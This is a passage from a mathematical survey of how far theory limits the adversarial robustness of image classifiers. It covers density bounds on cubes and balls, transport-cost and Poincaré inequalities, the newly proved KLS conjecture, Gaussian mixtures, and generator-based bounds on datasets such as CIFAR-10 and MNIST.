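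More noise helps only if the noise is very large. If the noise has width w in nearly every direction, the guarantee starts at a distance of about √(ln(1/w)/π) times the cube's diameter. This distance is less than the diameter only if w exceeds e^(−π), or 0.043, which is 11 grey levels. For the guarantee to start at b = 10 in the second case, the noise would have to cover 90% of the brightness range and would itself typically move an image by about 14. For the guarantee to start at the benchmark budget of 0.5, the noise would have to cover 99.8% of the range.

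Thin data can still be vulnerable when the guarantee is empty, because a thin class can lie close to another class. But robustness becomes possible, and Pal and colleagues constructed an example on the sphere where such high densities allow a robust classifier.

### Enlarged digits

To test whether a larger n always makes classifiers easier to fool, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels. This multiplies n by k² and every Euclidean distance between digits by k.

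They proved that the fundamental limit merely scales with the images. If every classifier of ordinary digits can be fooled on at least a fraction p of a class with budget b, then every classifier of the enlarged digits can be fooled on at least the same fraction with budget kb, and the converse holds.

For the first direction, any classifier for large images can also classify small ones if they are enlarged first. By assumption, a change of size b fools this combined classifier on a fraction p of the class. Enlarging turns that change into one of size kb, which fools the original classifier. For the converse, any classifier for small images can also classify large ones if each block is averaged first. Averaging shrinks a change of size kb to at most b, so if the original change fools the combined classifier, the averaged change fools the small-image classifier.

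Copying pixels adds coordinates without adding independent variation, like the single coin copied 10,000 times. Enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 leaves the required budget unchanged as a fraction of the typical distance, whereas with independent pixels that fraction would shrink to an eighth. So the number of coordinates alone cannot determine how robust a classifier can be.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by saying that U_c grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger n. Strictly speaking, the copied pixels confine the enlarged digits to a subspace with zero volume, so U_c is infinite and the cube theorem gives no guarantee. The enlargement theorem still holds because its proof does not use a density.

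In the experiments, networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digits grew. The fundamental limit had not tightened, so the training caused the increase. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, the curve of attack success against budget became about twice as wide when the digits grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56, and about twice as wide again at 112 × 112. At each size, the network went from robust to vulnerable over a narrow range of budgets.

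The authors suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. But networks that learned equivalent rules at every size would show the same doubling even if they were far from the limit.

They also compared 56 × 56 digits (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates), both of which have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable under both kinds of training. Since n is nearly equal, it cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it partly to a lower U_c for CIFAR-10, arguing that its images are more varied and their neighbouring pixels less strongly correlated. However, they did not measure U_c, and the two tasks also differ in how far apart their classes are and how hard they are to learn.

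### The same pictures at several resolutions

Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels lack, so in their June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large pictures and shrank them. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten generators (ResynthDB).

They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images along their principal directions of variation. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). With a constant λ, the volume would shrink exponentially as n grows, but λ rose with resolution, so the volume shrank even faster. For an average VegSeed class, λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

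The peak density of a class is at least one divided by the volume of its box, so the cube guarantee requires b to be at least about √(λ/π) times the cube's diameter. For VegSeed, this minimum is 50% of the diameter at the lower resolution and 96% at the higher one. Successful attacks in the experiments typically moved images by 0.1% to 1% of the diameter.

The rise in λ may be partly an artefact of having too few images per dimension. At 96 × 96, n is 27,648, and each VegSeed class had about 30,000 images, made by altering 300 originals. With so few images, the narrowest sides of the box come out too short. Even 30,000 independent Gaussian samples would inflate λ by roughly 0.4, and altered copies of the same originals probably inflate it more. The values at 32 × 32 are less affected and already make the guarantee vacuous at realistic budgets.

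The paper then reports experiments on 192 trained networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions on each dataset. Each network's robustness was measured as the smallest mean squared change per coordinate, b²/n, that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, with the corresponding Euclidean distances. The last two rows show how the theoretical limit would change for independent and for copied pixels.

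| | Distance at 64 × 64 | Distance at 400 × 400 | Change in distance | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 4.6 | × 1.6 | ÷ 15 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 5.2 | × 2.6 | ÷ 5.6 |
| ResynthDB | 0.93 | 1.2 | × 1.3 | ÷ 23 |
| Independent pixels | | | none | ÷ 39 |
| Copied pixels | | | × 6.25 | none |

Attacks became less visible at higher resolution on all three datasets, although their total Euclidean size grew. The changes fall between the two theoretical cases. But the measurements describe particular networks, and ordinary networks can weaken while the limit stays the same, as the enlarged digits showed. One of the four architectures resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before classifying it. On VegSeed, its undefended version tolerated a tenth as much mean squared error at the highest resolution as at the lowest, and the network's input size cannot explain the drop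 because it is fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the architecture is responsible.

They also extended the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong label. If the classifier assigns that label to at least a fraction V of the cube, an extra distance of √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough. This is about 1.5 for V = 0.1%, whatever the dimension. The guarantee still contains the factor U_c, so it is also vacuous for these pictures. In the experiments, forcing a chosen label on VegSeed took 3.8 times the mean squared error of an ordinary attack at 64 × 64 and 2.25 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

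### Balls instead of the cube

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compare density with the uniform density on a ball instead of the cube. Each class must lie inside some ball, and its density can be at most A times the uniform density on that ball. The constant A plays the same role as U_c.

In their basic model, each of two equally likely classes occupies a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2s apart, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. For b between s and 1 + s, the fraction of inputs open to attack is at least

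$$1 - \frac{A}{2}\left(1-(b-s)^2\right)^{n/2}.$$

With n = 3,072, s = 0.05 and uniform classes, the two balls overlap heavily, yet the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time. As on the sphere, most points in a ball lie close to any given flat surface through its centre, so most inputs are about s from the boundary, on the correct side. A change of 0.15 in the right direction fools the classifier on all but about one input in 10 million, while a random change of up to 0.15 fools it at most 5.5% of the time.

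Sutton and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks that separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, 90% of test images were vulnerable to attack. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to five times as large as the successful attack. At least one of these changed the label for 2.6% of the images. At ten times the size, the figure was 41%. A flat boundary would make these label changes far rarer, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack often failed to find the smallest change.

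The ball can have any size, so a small class can still meet the density condition. For example, a class uniform over a tiny ball has A = 1. A class can fail because of its shape, however. The smallest ball around a solid cube has roughly 2.07ⁿ times the cube's volume, so even images with independent, uniform pixels have an exponentially large A. The thin set with 20 long directions also fails.

A more general version of the theorem has no density condition, so it holds for any data. The classifier's boundary can be a bumpy surface above a flat one, and the guarantee depends on how high the bumps are and how much of the class lies near the flat surface. The result for random changes also limits how steep the bumps can be. To use this version, one must already know that the boundary runs close to most of the class.

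## Correlated Gaussians, log-concave data and mixtures

Comparing a class with the uniform density on a cube or a ball gives no guarantee when the class fills little of the cube or ball. Another approach uses the concentration of the class's own distribution. Dohmatob (2018) took this approach in *Limitations of adversarial robustness* and proved that if a class-conditional distribution satisfies a transport-cost inequality with noise level σ, then any classifier that makes some errors on the class can be fooled on most of it once b exceeds a modest multiple of σ. The theorem does not require the coordinates to be independent.

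### The transport-cost inequality

The inequality relates two measures of how far a distribution ν is from μ. The Wasserstein distance W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other in the cheapest way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν‖μ) is the average of ln(ν/μ) under ν, and it ignores distance altogether. The distribution μ satisfies the inequality with noise level σ if

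$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}$$

for every ν that has a density relative to μ.

The blow-up follows by an argument due to Marton. Let E be the part of the class that the classifier mislabels, with probability η, and let S be the set of inputs more than b away from E, with probability γ. Restricting μ to E gives a distribution whose divergence from μ is exactly ln(1/η), so it lies within σ√(2 ln(1/η)) of μ in Wasserstein distance. The restriction to S lies within σ√(2 ln(1/γ)). But turning one restriction into the other moves all the probability by more than b, so the triangle inequality gives

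$$b \le \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\eta}} + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}\right).$$

An attacker with a larger budget than this can therefore cause errors on more than a fraction 1 − γ of the class. If the classifier starts with 1% error, the attacker needs a budget of at most 6.07σ to raise the risk to 99%.

The argument also works with the average distance instead of the root-mean-square distance. For independent coordinates under Hamming distance, that weaker inequality holds with σ = √n/2 and gives the same budget as McDiarmid's inequality.

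Here η is the error rate within one class, and an attack succeeds if the altered input gets any other label. The bound is infinite for a perfect classifier. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, addressed that case with a different argument. If inputs from two equally common classes can be paired within distance b, every classifier fails on at least one member of each pair. That bound depends on how close the two classes are, whereas the 2018 theorem applies to one class at a time.

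The average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most σ(√(2 ln(1/η)) + √(π/2)). The formal statement of the 2018 theorem omits the 2 inside the first square root, although the paper's introduction includes it, and without it the bound is false for very small error rates η. For example, if inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the errors form a half-space with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the average distance is 6.36, but the bound as printed in the theorem is only 6.05.

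### Which distributions qualify

A distribution with density e^(−V) satisfies the inequality if every eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of V is at least 1/σ². This means that V curves upwards at least as strongly as it would for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A Gaussian meets this condition if every eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is at most σ², so its coordinates can be correlated.

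Some departures from this shape only raise the noise level σ. If a density is everywhere between half and twice that of a qualifying Gaussian, Dohmatob multiplies σ by 4, but the version of the perturbation rule in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) implies that a factor of 2 is enough. The rule is of little use if the density ratio grows exponentially with n. Applying a map with Lipschitz constant L to the data multiplies σ by at most L, so the results also cover Gaussian noise passed through a generator network.

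On a curved surface, the surface's own curvature counts towards the condition. For a sphere of radius R, Dohmatob takes σ = R, which is much too large. With R = 1 and η = 1%, the bound on the average distance to an error is then 4.29, which is more than the distance between any two points on the sphere. The sphere's curvature allows σ = R/√(n − 2). With n = 500, this lowers the bound to 0.19, about twice the 0.10 that Gilmer and colleagues obtained from the exact isoperimetric inequality.

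Independence is not sufficient for the inequality either. Independent coordinates with exponential tails violate it, because the inequality implies that every 1-Lipschitz function has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

### The covariance spectrum

For Gaussians, the exact cost is known. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and separately Borell, proved in the 1970s that half-spaces expand more slowly than any other sets of the same probability when the coordinates are independent with variance 1. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended this to any covariance matrix, before using half-spaces to measure real datasets. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, every error region E of probability η satisfies

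$$\mu(E_b) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\eta) + \frac{b}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}\right)$$

in Euclidean distance. The proof writes the input as a linear image of independent standard Gaussians. This map stretches distances by at most √λ₁, so a budget of b on the inputs is worth at least b/√λ₁ on the underlying Gaussians.

The bound is exact for a half-space that cuts across the direction of greatest variance. Expanding such a half-space from 1% to 99% probability therefore takes 4.65 standard deviations along that direction. An input's typical distance from the mean is the square root of the total variance, which is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues. If the direction of greatest variance accounts for a fraction s of the total, the required perturbation is 4.65√s times the typical distance.

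| Share of variance in the top direction | Budget as a share of typical length |
|---|---|
| 1/3,072 (independent coordinates with equal variance, n = 3,072) | 8.4% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 104% |
| 10% | 147% |
| 30% | 255% |
| 100% (one coordinate copied) | 465% |

The number of coordinates matters only through s. In effect, 1/s replaces n, and it is about 3.3 when s is 30%. Independent coordinates with very unequal variances hinder the attacker just as much as correlated ones, because rotating the axes turns any Gaussian into one with independent coordinates and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Hamming distance, unlike Euclidean distance, depends on the choice of axes.

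A share of 30% arises when all coordinates have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The top direction is then a uniform brightening or darkening. An attacker who needs the full 4.65 standard deviations must shift every pixel by 2.55 of its own standard deviations, which is a large change. Even raising the risk from 1% to 10% requires a shift of 57% of the typical length.

Gilmer and colleagues' measurements on MNIST support the same conclusion, although the digits are not Gaussian. They found an average distance of 6.59 to the region of the most extreme 1% of digits. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no pixel's variance can exceed 1/4, and the typical length of the 784-pixel digits is at most 14. The average distance is therefore at least 47% of the typical length. For a Gaussian with 784 independent coordinates of equal variance, the figure would be 8.3%. To match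 MNIST, a Gaussian would need at least 4% of its total variance in the direction of greatest variance.

These figures describe the classifier whose errors are hardest to reach. In the 30% case with n = 3,072, if the other 70% of the variance is spread evenly over the remaining directions, a classifier whose errors form a half-space across one of those directions is vulnerable to perturbations of 7% of the typical length. A dominant direction therefore allows a classifier to be robust but doesn't make robustness likely. The MNIST network that Gilmer and colleagues tested had errors much closer to the digits.

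### Per-pixel budgets

Dohmatob also extended the theorem to ℓ∞ distance, where b limits the change to each coordinate. The corollary divides the Euclidean budget by √n, so a change of order σ/√n per coordinate would be enough to fool any imperfect classifier. This is correct only if the attacker can spread the change evenly across coordinates. If the nearest error lies along a single coordinate, that coordinate must change by the full Euclidean distance.

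For data with 784 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and errors wherever the first coordinate is below −2.33, the corollary implies 99% risk at a budget of 0.22, but the actual risk is 1.7%. Prescott and colleagues showed that regions of this kind expand most slowly in ℓ∞ distance. Reaching 99% risk in this example requires a budget of 4.65, regardless of dimension.

Dohmatob's simulation did not expose the problem because it used a classifier that averages its inputs. That classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal, so the best attack changes every input by the same amount, and the factor √n is correct. He also attacked a network that was 98% accurate on MNIST. Its accuracy fell slowly as the ℓ∞ budget grew and then dropped sharply, and he took this as agreement with the corollary. But he did not estimate σ for the digits, and many vulnerable networks would produce a curve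 of this shape for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

### Log-concave distributions

A density e^(−V) is log-concave if V is convex. This class includes Gaussians, uniform distributions on convex bodies, and products of exponential or Laplace (two-sided exponential) distributions. Dohmatob uses "log-concave" for the stronger condition that V has curvature at least 1/σ². The uniform and Laplace examples fail this condition because their V is constant or linear in places, where its curvature is zero.

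General log-concave distributions satisfy a weaker requirement, the Poincaré inequality. It bounds the variance of any smooth function f by its average squared slope:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) \le C_P\, \mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f|^2.$$

Taking linear test functions gives C_P ≥ λ₁. In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that for log-concave distributions C_P is also at most a universal constant times λ₁. Geometrically, this would mean that half-spaces are, up to a constant factor, the slowest sets to expand in any log-concave distribution. For Gaussians, this holds exactly.

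The conjecture was still open in September 2026. The paper that posed it proved a bound on C_P of order n for isotropic distributions (mean zero and variance 1 in every direction). The attacker's budget grows like √C_P, so this bound gave a budget of order √n, the same order as the typical length of a data point. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (Li and Zadik, 2026) traces the later improvements. Lee and Vempala reduced the bound to order √n, which gives a budget of order n^(1/4). Chen reached a bound below every fixed positive power of n in 2021. Klartag lowered it to order log n in 2023, and Letwin to order √(log n) in 2026.

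Three papers proved the conjecture in October 2026. Song and Zhang (2026), in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, submitted a first version on 1 October and a revision on 4 October. The first version still contained a factor that grew extremely slowly with n, and the revision removed it. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, combined Song and Zhang's criterion with new estimates, and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, also working closely with AI models, obtained an explicit constant:

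$$C_P \le 25\,\lambda_1.$$

With a number in place of an unknown constant, one can work out the attacker's budget. Let f be the distance from an input to the error region. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so a standard consequence of the Poincaré inequality, given in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\theta(f-\mathbb{E}f)} \le \left(1-\frac{\theta^2 C_P}{4}\right)^{-2} \quad\text{for } |\theta| < \frac{2}{\sqrt{C_P}}.$$

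Since f is zero on 1% of inputs, Markov's inequality with the best negative θ shows that the average of f is at most 4.15√C_P. With a positive θ, it shows that f exceeds its average by more than 4.15√C_P on at most 1% of inputs. The two bounds add up to 8.3√C_P, which, with the constant 25, is about 42 standard deviations along the top direction.

The true worst case is probably much lower, because Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan did not fully optimise their constant. It cannot be below 5.5 standard deviations, the distance required for a half-space across a single Laplace coordinate. For isotropic data, a budget of 42 is 75% of the typical length at n = 3,072 and 11% at n = 150,528. Like the Gaussian result, the bound depends on λ₁, so a dominant direction weakens it in the same way.

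### Exponential tails

Under the Poincaré inequality alone, the budget grows like ln(1/η) instead of √(ln(1/η)), so higher accuracy brings a larger gain in robustness. Suppose, for example, that the errors fill a half-space along one coordinate. Cutting η from 1% to 0.01% moves that half-space from 2.8 to 6.0 standard deviations from the centre if the coordinate is Laplace, and from 2.3 to 3.7 if it is Gaussian.

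Stronger results are available for log-concave distributions whose projections onto every direction have Gaussian tails. Bizeul conjectured that these distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than the Poincaré inequality, with a constant that depends on the width of the tails but not on n. The log-Sobolev inequality implies the transport-cost inequality, so Dohmatob's theorem would then apply with a σ of the same order as the tail width. Li and Zadik proved the inequality with a constant larger by a factor of n^(1/4), which multiplies σ by n^(1/8). At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proof of the full conjecture in a release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026.

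The difference between the two kinds of tail also affects what training can achieve. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness applies to inputs with a typical length of about 1 and Gaussian-type concentration. If a model with p parameters fits m noisy training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(mn/p), up to logarithmic factors. Its output must change steeply somewhere unless p is at least about mn.

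Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proved that exponential concentration gives the same threshold if a complexity term Q, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61m. If Q is larger, the guaranteed steepness can fall by a factor of order √(Q/m). Peter constructed an example with independent Laplace coordinates where this loss occurs.

The distribution of photographs is unlikely to be log-concave. In a log-concave distribution, the density halfway between two inputs is at least the geometric mean of their densities. But the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which would have a much lower density than either original. A distribution with several separate clusters is a more natural model.

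### Mixtures

A mixture first picks one of K components at random and then draws an input from it. For example, a mixture might have ten equally likely Gaussian components, with variance 1 in every direction and every pair of centres 20 apart. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can have all its errors in one component, on the side facing away from the others. The error rate in that component is then 10%, and a budget of 3.6 brings 99% of its inputs within reach of an error. But even with a budget of 10, the attacker can fool fewer than one in a billion inputs from the other nine components, so the adversarial risk stays at about 10%.

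When η is at least 1/K, the errors can fill a whole component. Suppose the classifier mislabels everything in one of the ten components and is right about the rest, with its boundaries halfway between the centres. The error rate is 10%, and a budget of 4.65 raises the risk by less than one in 10 million. In general, errors can fill one well-separated component after another, so no theorem can guarantee a risk noticeably above

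$$\frac{\lceil K\eta\rceil}{K},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 100 components and η = 1%, the limit equals the error rate itself, and the attacker may gain nothing.

Concentration within the components still guarantees that at least about 1/K of inputs are vulnerable. At least one component has an error rate no lower than the overall rate η, and if η is 1%, a budget of 4.65 makes 99% of that component vulnerable. If every component has a 1% error rate, the same budget makes 99% of all inputs vulnerable. The risk therefore depends on how a classifier's errors are distributed across components, which cannot be determined from the overall error rate.

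The gaps between components need not be large compared with other distances. With n = 3,072, two inputs from the same component are typically 78 apart, and two from different components are typically 81 apart. Someone who looked only at pairwise distances could easily miss the components that stop the expansion.

An attacker with a larger budget can cross the gaps between components. The components are shifted copies of one another, so any input within 4.65 of an error has counterparts in the other components within 24.65 of that error. With a budget of 24.65, a 1% error rate in any one component leads to at least 99% risk over the whole mixture. That budget is less than a third of the typical distance between two inputs, but it is enough to move an input from one component to another. If the components are different kinds of image, the altered image may no longer show the same thing.

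The Poincaré and transport-cost inequalities greatly overstate how far an attacker must move an input to cross the gap. For two such components, C_P is about 10²¹ because the density in the middle of the gap is so low, and σ would have to be at least 30 billion. Both inequalities are sensitive to how rarely inputs fall in the gap, but an attacker can jump across it, so they only have to cover its width.

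Mixtures cause less trouble when their components overlap. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* describes a theorem by Chen, Chewi and Niles-Weed for components that each satisfy a Poincaré inequality. The mixture also satisfies one, with a constant that does not depend on the number of components, if the chi-squared divergence between any two components stays below a fixed limit. This divergence measures how poorly the two components overlap. For Gaussians with variance 1 and centres a distance D apart, it is e^(D²) − 1, which is 1.7 at D = 1 and about 8,100 at D = 3, so the components must overlap considerably.

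Dohmatob's theorem avoids the gaps between classes by treating each class separately, but its guarantee on the overall risk is still limited. If a classifier of ten equally common classes makes all its errors in one class, the theorem guarantees an overall risk of only about 10%. A single class can also have several clusters, such as photographs of dogs indoors and outdoors, and the noise level for that class may then be too large for the theorem to be useful.

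Dohmatob suggested that robustness might depend on the local curvature of the density, because Gaussian mixtures can approximate almost any distribution and are locally log-concave. The ten-component example has the same local curvature near every centre, yet a component's vulnerability depends on whether the classifier makes errors there.

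## Images generated from Gaussian noise

A generator network g turns a random noise vector z, called the latent vector, into an image g(z). The k coordinates of z, called latent coordinates, are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, but the pixels of g(z) can depend on one another in complicated ways. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that every image is generated this way. The attacker's budget then depends on how far g stretches distances.

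### Carrying concentration through the generator

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L. Let E be the error region, with probability η, and let A be the set of latent vectors whose images fall in E. Then A also has probability η. If z is within b/L of some z′ in A, the image g(z) is within b of g(z′), which lies in E. Every latent vector in the (b/L)-expansion of A therefore produces an image in E_b, and Gaussian isoperimetry gives

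$$\mu(E_b) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\eta) + \frac{b}{L}\right).$$

Going from 1% error to 99% risk takes a budget of at most 4.65L.

Fawzi and colleagues used the label-change definition, so their theorem also covers classifiers that make no mistakes. If a classifier gives label i to a fraction p_i of the images, an attacker with budget b can change the label of at least a fraction

$$\sum_i \left[\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i) + \frac{b}{L}\right) - (1-p_i)\right].$$

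Each term counts the members of one class that lie within reach of the other classes. With two equally common labels the sum reaches 99% at b = 2.58L, and with ten it does so at 1.81L. (The paper's simplified formula for many equal classes has b where it needs b/L in one exponent, so it overstates the risk when L is above 1.)

The bound is exact if g only rescales distances and the classifier has two classes separated by a flat boundary in latent space. Other boundaries can be far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a latent space divided into unit cubes with alternating labels, like a checkerboard. With 100 latent coordinates, a latent change of 0.05 can switch the label of at least 99.4% of inputs, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

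Neither n nor k appears in the bound, but k limits how small L can be. For Gaussian noise the Poincaré constant is 1, so the variance of each pixel is at most its average squared slope. The total variance over all pixels is therefore at most kL², which means that L is at least 1/√k times the typical distance from an image to the average image. With k = 100, a common choice in early image generators, the budget of 4.65L is at least about 47% of that distance. The strength of the guarantee thus depends on the number of latent coordinates, as it depended on n for independent pixels, and 100 is too few for the theorem to guarantee small perturbations.

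### Staying within the generator's range

Fawzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. An in-distribution attack must end at another image that the generator can produce, while an unconstrained attack may end anywhere in pixel space. The proof above moves from one latent vector to another, so the attacks it constructs are in-distribution. An unconstrained attacker can use these attacks too, and so never needs a larger perturbation.

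Letting an attacker use images outside the generator's range need not help much. Given any classifier f, one can build another that replaces its input with the nearest image in the generator's range and then applies f. Suppose an attacker changes the new classifier's answer by moving a generated image x to x′. The generated image nearest to x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so by the triangle inequality it lies at most twice as far from x as x′ does. It also has a different label from x under f. An unconstrained attack on the new classifier therefore needs at least half the budget of an in-distribution attack on f.

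Two classifiers can also share their vulnerable points. If they disagree on at most a fraction δ of generated images, and no label covers more than 1/2 − δ of the images, a single perturbation of size b changes both answers on at least a fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-b^2/(2L^2)} - 2\delta.$$

### The limits on SVHN and CIFAR-10

To evaluate the theorem numerically, Fawzi and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) with 100 latent coordinates on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The table gives the perturbation size that changes the label of a quarter of the generated images, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

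| | Latent change | In-distribution image change | Unconstrained image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10: limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the SVHN network came within a factor of 2.4 of the limit. The gap is much wider in image space, partly because the limit there must allow for the places where the generator stretches distances most. Fawzi and colleagues estimated this maximum stretching by gradient search around 100 latent vectors. If the search missed places where the generator stretches more, the true limits are looser than those in the table.

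A tenth of an image's length is also several times the Euclidean budget of 0.5 that robustness benchmarks allow on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee covers only a quarter of images. The result therefore does not rule out a classifier that withstands every attack within that budget.

These limits apply to generated images. To extend them to real images, Fawzi and colleagues assumed that moving generated images an average distance of δ can turn their distribution into the real one. For ten equally common classes, the average distance from a real image to a change of label is then at most 0.47L + δ. To guarantee that this average is at most 0.5, the generator's images would have to match real ones to within less than 0.5 on average, measured pixel by pixel. They did not estimate δ for either dataset.

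### Separated classes need a steep generator

Gaussian noise is supported on a connected space, and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets. A generator with a finite Lipschitz constant L is continuous, so if cats and dogs form two sets of images with a gap between them, a generator that produces both must also produce something in the gap.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out how steep the generator must be when the gap is merely sparse. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with variance 1 and centres a distance D apart,

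$$L \ge e^{D^2/8}.$$

This is 90 at D = 6 and about 5 × 10²¹ at D = 20.

Allowing the generator some mistakes does not make the guarantee useful. Suppose two equally common classes are D apart and at most 1% of generated images may fall between them. The latent regions for the two classes are at least D/L apart, and the strip between them holds at most 1% of the Gaussian's probability, so L must be at least 40D. The theorem then guarantees a change of label for 99% of images only if the budget is more than 100D.

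Fawzi and colleagues' general theorem partly avoids this problem by allowing the generator to jump. If two latent vectors a distance t apart give images at most J + Lt apart, an attacker who moves the latent vector by t needs a budget of at most J + Lt. For the ten Gaussian clusters with centres 20 apart, J = 20 and L = 1 give a budget of 24.65 to go from 1% to 99%, the same as the direct calculation. But the theorem still gives no guarantee for budgets smaller than J.

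In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) objected that people classify images with few errors and seem hard to fool with small changes, so the L needed to fit real images "may be prohibitively large". Fawzi and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion. Their theorem covers every classifier, including a person, so if people are robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many latent coordinates. They saw no contradiction at k = 100, where the limits are loose enough to allow human robustness.

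It is unclear how well separated the classes of real images are. Salmona and colleagues trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, on noisy copies of two MNIST digits, a 3 and a 7. Neither model reproduced the two clusters, but both did better on the full collection of 3s and 7s, whose clusters are less distinct. They suggest that the success of such generators on face photographs may mean that faces do not form well-separated clusters.

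A large L does not prove that the data fail to concentrate, either. For example, a generator that copies its noise but adds 0.001 sin(10⁶z₁) to the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1,001, although every output lies within 0.001 of a plain Gaussian sample.

### One generator per class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, gave each class its own generator, so no generator has to stretch across the gap between classes. They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant with a local one. For class i, L_i must bound the stretching within a fixed radius of a random latent vector, with probability at least 1 − δ. If class i makes up a fraction p_i of the data and the classifier's error rate on it is η_i, the adversarial risk is at least

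$$\sum_i p_i\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\eta_i) + \frac{b}{L_i}\right) - \delta,$$

provided that b is no more than the radius times L_i. This is the error-region definition again, so a perfect classifier escapes.

They estimated L_i for a conditional GAN trained on MNIST and for BigGAN, which generates ImageNet pictures. For BigGAN they used ten classes and shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels ("ImageNet10"). For each class they drew 1,000 latent vectors, tried 2,000 random neighbours of each within a radius of 0.5, and recorded the largest ratio of image distance to latent distance for each vector. The estimate for a class is the 99.9th percentile of these ratios. The estimates include 7.8 for the digit 3, 10.3 for the digit 4, 10.4 for hartebeest and 14.5 for jeep.

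An ordinary GAN trained on all the digits at once had an estimate of 27.01. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes Fawzi and colleagues' bound vacuous for budgets below 3. That is true of the simplified bound, which applies when each class covers at most half the images. If the estimate is right, the full sum with ten equally common labels still guarantees a change of label for about 18% of images at b = 3.

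Random neighbours tend to miss the steepest direction, so the procedure underestimates L, as the authors acknowledge. If a generator with 100 latent coordinates stretched only along one direction, the same everywhere, the procedure would give a little under half the true value.

The next table compares the limits on accuracy under attack with the best accuracy among the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to be robust. The networks were trained on generated images and attacked on generated test images.

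| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST: limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Generated MNIST: best trained network | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10: limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet10: best trained network | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

The limits assume error rates of 1.5% on the digits and 15% on ImageNet10, so accuracy on ImageNet10 without an attack would be 85%. Concentration accounts for a loss of only five percentage points at b = 3, whereas the trained network lost more than fifty.

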